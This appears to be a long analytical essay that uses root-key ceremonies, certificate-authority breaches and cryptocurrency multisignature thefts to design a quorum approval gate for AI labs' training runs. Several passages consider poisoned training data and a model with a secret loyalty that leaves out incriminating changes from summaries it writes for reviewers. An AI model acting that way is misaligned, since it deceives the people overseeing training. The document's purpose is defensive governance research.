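On 11 October 2026, ICANN began signing with a new root key. It announced four days later that the change had gone as planned, although it was assessing reports that some systems had been affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

The old key had been signing for exactly eight years, although ICANN originally planned to change keys every three. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, attribute the delay first to the pandemic. ICANN then generated a replacement in April 2023 but had to abandon it because the manufacturer was ending support for the HSMs that protected it. Staff moved to another supplier's HSMs and, in April 2024, generated the key now in use. A lab should check how long the manufacturer will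 support its HSMs before building a gate that depends on a key inside them.

Even an ICANN executive with a full quorum could not quietly swap the root key. Self-updating resolvers accept a new key only after they have seen it in the root zone, signed by the current key, for 30 days. ICANN published this key in January 2025, 21 months before it replaced the old one. Many independent organisations operate the resolvers, and any of them can refuse the new key or install one by hand. An AI lab would control every copy of the gate, so it would have to create this delay and independence deliberately.

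IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes the current plan to publish each new key about two years before it comes into use, so that a tested replacement is ready if ICANN needs it early. This is similar to registering reserve keys for a lab's key holders, except that ICANN's policy doesn't require the replacement to use a different algorithm. It still specifies RSA, an older algorithm that a large enough quantum computer could break.

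### What a lab could copy

Some parts of a lab's scheme could be almost as public as ICANN's. The lab need not keep secret the public keys, the hash of the gate's software, or the script for the session in which key holders create their keys and the lab first installs them in the gate. Outsiders could watch that session over a livestream and keep their own copies of the hash. An executive who later replaced the keys would have to explain why the gate no longer matched the recording.

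The audience's knowledge probably matters more than its size. *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2020) reports that recordings of the ceremonies typically get between a few hundred and a few thousand views. Damas expected the crypto officers to watch the staff-only ceremony especially closely, because they knew the process well enough to notice anything unusual. One former key holder watching a lab's ceremony could be more useful than thousands of casual viewers.

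Approving a training job is harder to witness than signing Verisign's file. That file contains a short list of public keys, and checking that it is the right file is mechanical, but a job manifest refers to secret code and data, and deciding whether to approve it takes judgement. If a lab livestreamed the approval, viewers would learn only that several people had signed a hash. The lab would need a few witnesses with permission to see the contents. It could also publish the hash of every manifest, so that an investigator could later confirm which version the holders had approved.

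Misuse would also be much less visible at an AI lab. Someone who misuses the root key has to send the resulting signature outside ICANN for it to have any effect, but a disloyal model used only inside a lab would leave nothing for the public to examine. Witnesses can report problems only with ceremonies they attend, so they wouldn't see a training job run without one.

Each key holder should keep a signing device somewhere the lab doesn't control, rather than a card in the lab's own safe. The lab would then have nothing on its premises to drill open, and people could sign from different places. Hallam-Baker (2020) proposed threshold signatures for the root key for the latter reason, but expected that approved hardware would take at least five years. A lab could avoid that wait by using multisignatures.

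Separate locations would also have helped during the pandemic, which kept all seven officers away in April 2020. If each officer had an independent 5% chance of missing a ceremony, at least five would be absent, leaving too few for a quorum, only about six times in a million. A lab should therefore check whether one event, such as a travel ban or a legal dispute with an evaluator, could make several of its key holders unavailable at once.

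ICANN had a good reason to keep a staff-only fallback, because it expected DNS lookups to start failing around the world in July 2020 if no ceremony took place. An AI lab that can't assemble its key holders can usually put off starting a training job, losing some time and money. It therefore has little need for a fallback that lets its own staff start new training, and an executive would have a strong incentive to declare the emergency that activates it.

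## Certificate authorities with a guarded root and an exposed signing system

ICANN can hold a long ceremony every time it uses its root key, because it normally does so only four times a year. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' keys, have to sign certificates all day, so they keep their most important key locked away and use other keys for automatic signing. In 2011 an intruder got one authority's machines to sign hundreds of false certificates, apparently without extracting a key. A lab in which key holders approve large training runs and a machine approves small ones would have a similar weakness.

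### Offline roots and online signing

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs to know that the public key it receives belongs to the bank. A certificate authority signs a certificate, which is a file that links the website's name to its key. Browser makers include a list of authorities' root keys in their software. An authority uses its root key to sign certificates for a few subordinate keys, then uses those keys to sign certificates for websites. The browser checks each signature from the website's certificate back to a root key on its list.

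If someone steals a subordinate key, the authority can revoke it and use the root to certify a new one. Replacing the root is much slower, because browsers must first add the new root to their lists. The oldest root at Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, was ten years old when the organization was planning its next root ceremony in July 2025 (Gable, 2025, *Preview of Let's Encrypt's upcoming Root Ceremony*).

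Certificate authorities rarely need to use their root keys. The industry's common rules, set out in the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, forbid authorities to sign ordinary website certificates with them. A root can stay disconnected for months, as long as the authority updates its list of revoked subordinate certificates at least once a year. For website certificates, the authority must sign each certificate and issue a newly signed revocation list at least every four or seven days, depending on how browsers check for revocation. An authority that issued 100,000 certificates a day would sign more than one a second, so people could not review each one.

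Certificate authorities are having to sign certificates more often. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025), where authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to shorten the maximum life of website certificates. It fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in March 2029, when a website that now needs two certificates a year will need eight.

### What the rules require

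The rules are strictest when an authority creates a root key. Staff must follow a script and divide control so that nobody can act alone. A qualified auditor must watch, or the authority must film the whole process. The auditor must also report on whether staff followed the procedure. Later, at least two trusted people must take part whenever the authority backs up, stores or recovers the key. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Network and Certificate System Security Requirements* (2025) also requires two people for physical access to a root system, which must have its own network.

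The rules contain much less about who must agree before a key is used to sign something. The Baseline Requirements have headings for "n out of m" control of private keys and for activating keys, but no text under either. One authorised person can directly command a root to sign a certificate, although a second person must help them reach the machine.

For everyday certificates, the rules rely mostly on automated checks. Since March 2025, software must test the format of each certificate before the authority signs it. Authorities must also check from several places on the internet that an applicant controls the website's name, and record how many of the checks agreed, such as 3 out of 4. This quorum of machines makes an authority harder to deceive from outside, but it doesn't divide control of the signing key among several people, and it doesn't help if an intruder controls the server that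 sends certificates for signing.

### DigiNotar's active keys

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that issued certificates for websites and government services. It kept its signing servers and HSM in a highly secured room, and staff activated the keys with smart cards. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, the security company Fox-IT's investigation for the Dutch government, traced how an intruder reached them from the internet:

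1. On 17 June 2011, the intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers.
2. Over the next twelve days, the intruder used those servers to get into the office network.
3. On 1 July, the intruder reached the network that contained the signing servers by sending connections through machines already under the intruder's control. The firewall between the networks had many exceptions.
4. On 2 July, the intruder first tried to create false certificates, and on 10 July succeeded.

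The intruder eventually took over all eight signing servers. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete.

Creating the false certificates required control of the servers and a key that somebody had activated in the HSM. DigiNotar had no records of when staff had used the smart cards that activated the keys, except for a report that one card had stayed in a vault throughout. But Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that some servers had been automatically producing revocation lists, which need signatures, so the keys must have been active. Staff had apparently left them active for this routine job, and the HSM would also sign a false certificate requested from the same server.

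Protecting a key does not control what gets signed with it. The HSM may have kept all of DigiNotar's private keys secret, but the intruder only needed to send the HSM signing requests.

Somebody then used a false certificate for Google's websites to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. DigiNotar had detected the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it did not learn of this one until someone posted it publicly on 28 August. *Operation Black Tulip*, an assessment by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticised DigiNotar for not immediately telling its customers or the government about the attack.

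DigiNotar could not separate its real certificates from the false ones. It stored its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found evidence of tampering. The intruder may also have been able to copy a real certificate's serial number and dates into a false one. Every certificate from the affected servers therefore became suspect.

A lab's signing machine would be exposed in the same way to an administrator acting on an executive's orders. The lab can reduce this risk by having the HSM check each request against the policy that the key holders signed, instead of relying on the server to check. It should use one key for experiments and another for checkpoints. The HSM should also number its signatures and send a record of each to a system that the same administrators can't edit. If there were 3,012 signatures and only 3,000 approved requests, investigators would know to look for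 12 unapproved signatures.

### DigiCert's 24-hour deadline

In July 2024, DigiCert, a large American certificate authority, had to revoke tens of thousands of certificates faster than its customers could replace them, even though its keys were safe.

Before issuing a certificate, an authority checks that the applicant controls the website's name. In one method, the applicant adds a random code to the name's DNS records. The code sometimes has to start with an underscore, so that it can't match the name of a real website. DigiCert (2024) discovered that it had not enforced this rule in about 0.4% of the relevant checks, because of a software change that began in August 2019. The codes were so long that an accidental match was practically impossible, but the Baseline Requirements still required DigiCert to revoke the certificates within 24 hours. DigiCert told customers that "No extensions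 or delays are permitted."

Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's incident report on a public Mozilla site, gives the timeline in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert tells customers that it will revoke the certificates within 24 hours |
| 30 July, 11:33 | DigiCert learns that a customer is seeking a court order to stop it |
| 30 July, 19:01 | A federal court in Utah grants the order |
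| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert gives every affected customer up to five days |
| 3 August, 20:47 | DigiCert confirms that it has revoked all 83,267 website certificates |

The customer was Alegeus, a company that runs healthcare accounts. Alegeus argued that revocation would harm millions of consumers while a delay would not harm DigiCert, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025). The court granted the order about an hour after Alegeus filed its request, before DigiCert could respond. The order barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates for seven days or until a hearing. By then, nobody had argued on behalf of the public, who benefit when certificate authorities follow strict rules. DigiCert helped Alegeus replace its certificates, and the court lifted the order on 3 August at the two companies' joint request.

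The order covered only one customer, but others were also asking for more time. DigiCert (2024) announced on 30 July that some critical infrastructure operators could not replace all their certificates without interrupting important services. Google's Chrome team told DigiCert that it could not grant exceptions because the whole industry had agreed the rules. The team left DigiCert to weigh the risks and said that the delay alone would not be a reason to punish the company. Nobody had the power to grant an exception, but DigiCert made one for itself, even though the rule was meant to bind it.

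DigiCert gave almost everyone the extra time, a much broader exception than it had to make. It had been refusing every request, so it had not recorded which customers had a strong case. Rowley reports that once the company allowed delays, requests overwhelmed its staff, who gave up trying to separate exceptional cases from ordinary ones.

In the public discussion of Rowley's report, one participant suggested a standard form for requesting a delay, so that an authority could sort the requests quickly. DigiCert objected that a form would imply that delays were allowed. Both concerns apply to AI labs. If a lab offers a form for skipping its data review, it will get many requests, but without any procedure it may have to invent one during a crisis, probably under the direction of the executive who wants the exception. If a lab allows any exceptions, it should define them narrowly beforehand and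 require the same quorum to approve each one.

Another participant argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before telling anyone, which would have left no time for a lawsuit. That would also have cut off healthcare accounts and other services without warning. Letting permissions expire is a better way to avoid the problem, and a lab could do this with its training jobs. The Baseline Requirements exempt very short-lived certificates from the revocation deadlines because they soon stop working anyway.

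The industry kept the 24-hour deadline, which was still in the June 2026 version of the rules, but tried to make it easier to meet. Shorter certificate lives push customers to automate replacement, and DigiCert blamed the lack of automation for most of the delay. In July 2025, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) also required every authority to keep a plan for mass revocation and test it each year. Of the 30 authorities that voted, 29 were in favour and one abstained. The tests can't involve revoking certificates that customers are using, so they may not show how many customers would miss the email.

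### Browser distrust and public logs

The Baseline Requirements bind authorities only when browser makers adopt and enforce them. A browser maker's main sanction is to remove an authority's root from its list of trusted roots, after which the browser warns users away from websites that depend on that root. The authority's keys still work, but its signatures lose most of their commercial value.

Google, Microsoft and Mozilla removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities after the discovery of more than 500 false certificates, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. DigiNotar went bankrupt. A more recent case involved no known break-in. In June 2024, Chrome announced that it would drop Entrust, a long-established authority, citing "a pattern of compliance failures" and broken promises to improve. Many of the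 failures were late revocations, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024).

DigiCert missed its own deadline about a month later, so the threat of removal does not guarantee compliance. The threat may still have limited the delay, because DigiCert set a final date for every customer and got the court order lifted in time to meet it. Browser makers also have to consider the websites that would stop working, so a large authority is harder to remove than a small one, and a single late revocation is unlikely to lead to removal.

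Browser makers can punish a certificate authority only for failures they discover. After DigiNotar, the industry developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs. An authority sends each certificate to logs that anyone can search, and major browsers reject certificates that lack signed proof of submission. Each log regularly publishes a hash that depends on all its entries, so its operator can't quietly delete one. An intruder could still get a false certificate for Google signed, but those browsers would reject it unless it was submitted to the logs. Google could then find it within days by searching the logs for its own name.

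Publishing the hashes of job manifests would protect a lab less well than publishing certificates protects Google, which can recognise a certificate it never requested. Only someone with access to the lab's records could spot an unapproved job.

### What could punish an AI lab

AI labs face no outside sanction as quick and direct as a certificate authority's removal from a browser's trust list. A browser maker can remove an authority through a software update, using rules the authority has already accepted and evidence anyone can check. An evaluator can publish a warning about a lab, and customers can leave. A regulator may be able to fine a lab or restrict its sales, but would normally have to investigate first, and the lab could appeal. Labs have not yet agreed on common rules for signing training runs, so an outsider would first have to establish what a lab had done wrong.

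The cloud companies that offer labs' models to their own customers could come closest to the browser's role by refusing to load any checkpoint that lacked the required signatures. But some of them have invested billions of dollars in the labs they would have to police. Their customers may also find a leading model much harder to replace than a certificate, and would ask for exceptions just as DigiCert's customers did. Refusing to host a model would do nothing about a disloyal model that the lab used only internally.

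The companies that supply a lab's computing power have more influence over internal use, because the lab can't train or run a large model without machines. A lab's contracts could require a supplier to suspend large training jobs if an outside key holder reports that someone has bypassed the gate. The supplier might hesitate because it would lose revenue. But an executive would need the supplier's consent as well as the lab's to remove this protection.

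## Bybit's key holders approved what they could not read

DigiNotar's equipment signed false certificates without a person looking at each one. Adding human reviewers doesn't always prevent this. On 21 February 2025, three executives at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit each signed what looked like a routine transfer. Their signatures were genuine, and together they gave thieves control of a wallet containing about $1.5 billion.

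### A routine transfer

Bybit kept a large reserve of ether, the Ethereum network's currency, in a cold wallet, meaning one whose keys stay on devices disconnected from the internet. Staff regularly moved some of it to a wallet used to pay customers' withdrawals. CriptoNoticias reported that Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, said the transfer at issue was for an initial amount of about 13,000 ether.

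The cold wallet ran on Safe, a free and widely used multisignature system. The wallet required signatures from 3 of 6 key holders, according to Cyfrin's *Unpacking the $1.4 Billion Bybit Hack*. Signers reviewed a transfer on Safe's web page, then approved it on a hardware wallet, a small device that stores a key and has its own screen. After two other executives had signed, Zhou added the last signature from home in Singapore, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report.

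Safe's team traced the attack to a developer's compromised computer, in a statement that the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published. The attackers had altered the web page that Bybit's signers used. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out from the altered code what happened each time someone signed:

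1. The page displayed the transfer that Bybit intended.
2. When the signer chose to sign, the page sent a different instruction to the hardware wallet.
3. The signer approved that instruction on the device.
4. The page attached the new signature to the original details, so the next signer would also see the intended transfer.

Zhou checked that the web address and the destination on the page were correct, but admitted he had not fully checked the details on the hardware wallet. About 30 minutes later, Bybit's chief financial officer phoned to say all the ether was gone.

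Checking the hardware wallet's screen carefully might not have revealed the attack. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what the signers could have seen. Some wallets would have listed the instruction's fields, including an unfamiliar address, a long string of letters and digits, and an "operation" code of 1 instead of the usual 0. Others could not display the data in readable form and would have asked the signer to approve it anyway. The attackers had also formatted the string to look like an ordinary transfer, and Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with operation code 1 on 14 January.

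### What the signatures authorised

A Safe wallet consists of two programs. The first holds the money and the address of the second, which contains the rules, including how many people must sign. A transaction with operation code 0 sends a request to another program. A transaction with code 1 runs another program as if it were part of the wallet, so that program can change the wallet's records.

The instruction that Bybit's executives signed used code 1 to replace the address of the rules with the address of a program the attackers had written. After that, the attackers no longer needed anyone's signature. It was as if two tennis club officers had signed what looked like a cheque but was a letter telling the bank to take its orders from a stranger. The attackers took 401,347 ether, about 31 times the amount Zhou said Bybit meant to move, as well as other tokens.

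The wallet accepted the same three signatures for moving money and for replacing its rules. An AI lab can avoid this by giving each key holder two keys, one valid only for training jobs and the other only for changes to the approval rule. If someone tricked the holders into signing a rule change with their job keys, the gate would reject the change. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) likewise proposes a separate approval path for changes to a wallet's rules.

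Ordinary code review would not have caught the attack. Investigators found no flaw in Safe's wallet program or in the source code of its web page, because the attackers had changed only the live copy that signers' browsers loaded. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) notes that auditors had examined the wallet program but not the approval interface. A lab should check the copy of the review software that its key holders actually run, as well as the stored source code.

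### Why three signers gave little protection

Sygnia, a security company that Bybit hired, found the same tampered file in the browser records of all three signers' computers (Sikder, 2025, *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*). The file appeared two days before the theft and activated only for Bybit's wallet and one other address. Someone replaced it with a clean version two minutes after the fraudulent transaction.

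This was a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards that are supposed to fail independently. If three signers each have an independent 10% chance of approving an attacker's false request, all three will approve it 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance that the attacker has altered the page they all use, and they all approve when that happens, the attacker's chance of success rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. Requiring six signers instead of three would reduce this only to 2.0%.

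The hardware wallets could have provided an independent check. If each signer had a separate 50% chance of noticing the switch on the device and raising the alarm, an altered page would get past all three only 12.5% of the time. The total would fall from 2.1% to about 0.35%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why giving existing signers a separate way to check a request can be more useful than recruiting more signers.

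Separate computers don't guarantee independence either. In October 2024, attackers stole about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lender, after infecting several developers' computers. Each screen showed a legitimate transaction while the hardware wallet received a malicious one, according to CertiK. Bybit had four months' warning that such an attack could work. It also kept using Safe even though it knew Safe didn't work with another of Bybit's security services, according to reporting cited in CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*. Zhou later said that Bybit should have switched to a better system.

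An AI lab's chief executive could tell the team that maintains the review page to leave something out, and so wouldn't need to hack the page.

### Drift's stored approvals

The Bybit theft was the largest in cryptocurrency until 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that Binance's own systems signed the transactions, so that case resembles DigiNotar more than Bybit. A smaller theft in April, from the trading platform Drift Protocol, is more relevant to key holders because it involved approvals that people gave in advance.

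Any two of the five members of Drift's Security Council could change its most important settings, and there was no delay before a change took effect. Signed transactions on Solana, the network Drift uses, normally expire within minutes. But Solana also lets people sign transactions that stay valid indefinitely, which is useful for signing offline. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs how the attackers used this feature:

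- **By 23 March**, two council members had signed transactions that the attackers could submit later. BlockSec attributes this to phishing or misleading requests.
- **On 27 March**, Drift changed the council's membership, which made those signatures useless.
- **By 30 March**, the attackers had again obtained two approvals, this time from the new council.
- **On 1 April**, the attackers submitted the stored approvals and took control of Drift's settings.

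The attackers then made Drift accept a nearly worthless token as valuable collateral, raised the withdrawal limits, and borrowed real assets against the token. They took about $285 million in 31 withdrawals over roughly 12 minutes. Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* reports that they had spent six months preparing and had met Drift contributors in person under false identities.

The three-day expiry suggested earlier for a lab's launch requests might not have stopped this, because the last approval could have been only two days old. A lab also needs to show every key holder a list of unused approvals and let holders withdraw their own. At Drift, only whoever controlled the stored transaction could cancel the signers' approvals.

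Drift was right to invalidate old signatures when its council changed. But BlockSec suggests that the council change may have helped the attackers, because signers expect unusual administrative requests during a handover. A lab could avoid this risk by approving no new training jobs until a handover is complete.

### Remedies and their limits

Readable signing, often called clear signing, means the signer's device shows what a request will do in terms the signer can understand. Bybit's wallet made this difficult because it could run almost any instruction, including one nested inside another. Rivas and colleagues argue that a wallet limited to the few kinds of transfer Bybit needed could have shown each one clearly. A lab could similarly restrict job manifests to a fixed format with a short list of possible changes.

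Listing the fields isn't enough if the signer doesn't know what they mean. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) found in user research that people misunderstood raw signature data and had misplaced confidence in existing signing screens. A lab would have to test its display on actual directors, perhaps by occasionally including a false request in a drill and counting how many sign it.

A signer can also get the details of the request from a source other than Safe's page, recompute the hash on a separate computer, and compare the result with the hash on the device. GridPlus, which sells a competing hardware wallet, points out that comparing the device's hash with one on Safe's page would have proved nothing, because the altered page could have displayed a matching hash. Even careful people can miss the comparison with the device. Candide's *What Blind Signing Actually Means* describes a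 signer who checks a transaction in a separate decoding program, then approves two hashes on the device without knowing whether they belong to that transaction.

Giving each signer different software would make it harder for one altered program to deceive them all, but different programs can share a component. In November 2026, an attacker stole about $12.6 million from Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange system whose operators hold shares of its keys. The attacker extracted those shares by exploiting a flaw in a third-party networking library, according to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*.

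Signing devices can share a weakness too. Molly White reports in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* that thieves stole from more than 300 wallets, which one reseller had apparently sold. Investigators found an added chip and antenna in some of the devices. A lab should buy its signing devices from more than one manufacturer, through separate sellers.

Spending limits work only if an attacker can't remove them first. Drift's attackers raised the withdrawal limits before taking the money, and Bybit's attackers replaced the program that would have enforced a limit inside the wallet. A separate system has to enforce the limit, and the signatures that approve ordinary requests must not be enough to change it. For a lab, the nearest equivalent is a cap on computing power, though a job small enough to stay under the cap could still install a backdoor.

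A delay gives people time to cancel a bad request, but it helps only if someone examines the request during that time. Bybit discovered its theft after the money had gone. A one-day delay on changes to the wallet's rules would only have postponed the theft by a day if nobody had looked at the pending change. At a lab, at least one outsider should check each pending rule change without using the lab's review page, and should have the power to cancel it.

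### What key holders could check in an hour

A director approving a large training run might see a hash and a one-page summary, perhaps written by the lab's own AI model. If every key holder relies on that summary, they all depend on one source, as Bybit's signers did. An executive could have someone alter the summary, and a model with a secret loyalty might leave out the change that would pass its loyalty on to the model being trained.

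An ordinary program can produce a more reliable list of what changed since the last approved job, because anyone with the two manifests can run it and get the same list. AI models could still help explain the changes. Each group of key holders should use a model from a different company and give it the original files rather than the lab's summary.

Using the three groups from the lab scheme, an hour's review might look like this:

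| Key holder | What they could check in an hour | What they would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Director | The purpose and cost of the job, whether any training control is off, and whether anyone has refused a similar request | That the code and data match their descriptions |
| Member of safety staff | Changes to the reward settings and behaviour specification, whether the data filter is the version they tested, and a small sample of data | The rest of the data, and any code they have not reviewed |
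| Outside evaluator | The manifest's hash, calculated on their own computer, and whether the lab has listed the machines it will use | That unfamiliar code is safe, and that the lab has no undisclosed machines |

The small sample would catch only widespread problems. A person who spent 30 seconds on each training document could read 120 in an hour. If 3% of the documents were poisoned, the sample would have a 97% chance of including at least one. If an attacker hid 250 poisoned documents among 10 million, the chance would be about 0.3%, and the reader would still have to recognise the document as harmful.

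Only a technical team with much more time and access could check the rest. It would need to rebuild the training program from its source code, search the full dataset, test whether the filter removes what it should, and trace the starting checkpoint's ancestry. At least one such team should come from outside the lab. Even a team that did all this could miss a sophisticated poisoning method such as Phantom Transfer.

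This work could take weeks, so it should start while the lab is still preparing the run. The team would give its report directly to the key holders, with the hashes of everything it examined. The holders could then use their hour to check the manifest against those hashes and examine anything that has changed.

Each holder should also sign a short statement of what they personally checked. Otherwise, the directors may assume the safety staff examined the data, while the safety staff assume the outside team did. The gate could block the job until the signed statements cover every item on an agreed list.

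## Ronin and Multichain had quorums that one party controlled

The thieves who robbed Bybit had to deceive three people who each controlled their own key. Those who robbed Ronin, a network built for a video game, only had to break into one company, because its systems could produce all five signatures they needed. Multichain, a service for moving cryptocurrency between networks, apparently depended on one person's cloud account.

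### Ronin's fifth signature

Sky Mavis, a Vietnamese company, built the Ronin network for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved money between Ronin and Ethereum through a bridge, a system that locks currency on one network and issues the equivalent on another. Nine computers called validators approved these transfers, and any five could release money. Sky Mavis chose a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network.

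Sky Mavis ran four of the nine, so it seemed to need at least one outsider. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains how that stopped being true:

1. In November 2021, Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users. It asked the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran another validator, to help it provide free transactions.
2. The DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign various transactions on its behalf.
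3. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.
4. On 23 March 2022, attackers inside Sky Mavis's systems took over its four validators and used the old permission to get the DAO's signature.

The attackers got in by deceiving one employee, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, in two transactions. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Linked By An Unstable Bridge* puts the loss at $614 million, and The Block's *From hack to OP Stack* (2026) at $625 million. The FBI attributed the theft to the North Korean hacking group Lazarus.

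Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and it discovered the theft six days later, when a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. If an executive misused a lab's keys, no user would notice missing money and complain, so the lab would have to check for misuse routinely.

Sky Mavis raised the quorum to 8 of 9 and replaced its four validators. Ronin had 11 validators by the time Sky Mavis published *Back to Building*, with plans for 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. When the bridge reopened in June, Ronin introduced withdrawal limits and a separate voting process for changing the validators or the quorum.

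Who controlled Ronin's validators mattered more than how few there were, which was the cause given in Ronin's alert. A quorum of 11 out of 20 would have been no safer if Sky Mavis had run ten validators and could sign for one more. Raising the quorum from five of nine to eight of nine was more useful, because an attacker with the same five signatures would then have needed three more. It also made the bridge less reliable. If each validator were independently unavailable 5% of the time, too few would be available to sign about 7% of the time under the higher quorum, compared with 0.003% under the lower one.

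### Permissions that outlast their purpose

A permission like the Axie DAO's can easily survive because no one removes it unless they remember it, and leaving it in place causes no visible problem. Anyone who looked at Ronin's list of validators would still have seen nine, with Sky Mavis running only four.

The same thing could happen at an AI lab during a busy launch. An outside evaluator tired of approving restarts at 3 a.m. might let the lab's staff sign on the evaluator's behalf for two weeks. If nobody cancelled the permission, an executive could use it months later to approve a different job without consulting the evaluator.

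A lab could avoid this by making these permissions expire, as its job permissions do. The gate should also limit each permission to a particular job and let every key holder see who can currently sign for whom. Lending out a signature changes who can form a quorum, so it should require the same approval as changing the quorum rule. Forbidding lending and having a reserve holder take over is safer still, as long as the reserve is as independent of the lab as the holder being replaced.

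### Multichain's servers

Multichain, also a bridge, kept shares of each key on several servers called nodes, which signed using a form of multi-party computation called a threshold signature. LI.FI described the nodes as run by "various organizations, institutions, and individuals". The Fantom Foundation, which ran another network and later sued Multichain, said Multichain had promised in its user agreement that no single person could control the nodes.

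Multichain gave a very different account in July 2023, when it announced its closure. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun's Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), the company said Chinese police had taken its chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home on 21 May. The node operators told the team that they had lost access to their servers. All the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could log in to. The Block reported that the police had also taken Zhaojun's computers, phones, hardware wallets and the phrases used to recover keys.

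Users were already reporting stuck transactions, and the team could not fix them. On 4 June, developers got into Zhaojun's home computer with his family's help, according to ForkLog. On 7 July, someone moved users' assets to unknown addresses. Two days later, Zhaojun's sister moved much of what remained, which the company said was an attempt to preserve it. The police then detained her too.

Sources outside the company support some of this. The Singapore High Court's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024) records that more than $127 million left the bridge on 7 July. Fantom's chief executive, Michael Kong, said in DL News' *Singapore court ruling fans suspicions* that a law firm hired by Fantom had confirmed the arrest.

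The court awarded Fantom about $2.2 million, but the award does not confirm Multichain's account of the servers. Multichain did not take part in the case, so the judge relied mainly on Fantom's version of the facts and made no finding on the merits of Fantom's allegations. The best evidence for Multichain's account is that it contradicts the company's own advertising, and a company has little reason to invent a story that does so. However, the account also blamed someone who was in custody and could not reply.

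Nobody has established who took the money. Kong first suggested that local police might have targeted a wealthy chief executive, but later doubted that the police had moved the funds and said that someone connected to Multichain might have. A person familiar with the company told DL News that the team had not planned an inside job. In November 2023 the bridge briefly worked again, and one user made $1 million from it. Kong believed that former team members were responsible, which would mean that some still had access.

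The US Justice Department had some of the stolen USDC frozen under a warrant, but later said it would lift the warrant because it could not identify the hackers. The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025) reports that a bankruptcy court ordered the freeze to continue while liquidators tried to recover $63 million.

If the company described its servers accurately, anyone who controlled the cloud account could lock out every operator at once. The owner of a cloud account can usually also copy its servers' disks, and might have been able to collect enough key shares to sign alone. No public evidence shows that the thief did this, but a higher quorum would not have prevented it, because all the shares would still have been in the same account.

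### Counting the separate parties

A lab can look for this kind of hidden control before it relies on a quorum:

1. For each key holder, list the employer, the administrator of the signing device, the account that hosts the key or its backup, the hardware vendor, whoever can recover or replace the key, and the legal jurisdiction.
2. For each party on the list, mark every holder whose signature that party could produce or compel, including through a temporary permission.
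3. Find the smallest number of parties who could together satisfy the approval rule.

Some of these parties have more direct power than others. An administrator or the owner of a cloud account may be able to sign without the holder knowing. An employer usually has to pressure the holder, and a hardware vendor would have to ship a malicious update or make a mistake that somebody else exploits. These differences are a reason to count direct control separately from influence.

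Ronin's quorum of five validators required only two parties from the start, because Sky Mavis ran four validators and needed just one other operator. The leftover permission reduced this to one party. After the quorum rose to eight of nine, Sky Mavis would have needed four of the other five validators, for a total of five parties if those validators were all independent. At Multichain, one party could meet any quorum because the nodes shared a hosting account.

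A small number isn't always a sign of bad design. Ripple offers a custody system with a 3 of 4 quorum, in which Ripple and the customer each run two nodes. Only two parties have to agree, but neither can sign alone. The test can also reveal a weakness shared by separate operators. NEAR divides signing keys among independent operators and lists Intel TDX as the protected hardware they use. This doesn't let Intel sign whenever it likes, but a serious flaw in TDX could expose several operators at once.

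Suppose an AI lab adopts the mixed rule from the worked scheme, which requires approval from two of three directors, two of four safety staff and one of two outsiders. For convenience, the lab's IT department buys nine identical devices, creates a key for each and keeps backups of the keys in case any are lost.

| | Directors | Safety staff | Outsiders | Fewest parties for a quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
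| Employer | Three different companies | The lab | Two evaluation organisations | 4 |
| Device administrator | Lab IT | Lab IT | Lab IT | 1 |
| Account hosting the backups | The lab's | The lab's | The lab's | 1 |
| Hardware vendor | Vendor A | Vendor A | Vendor A | 1 |
| Key recovery | Lab IT | Lab IT | Lab IT | 1 |
| Jurisdiction | US | US | US and UK | 1 |

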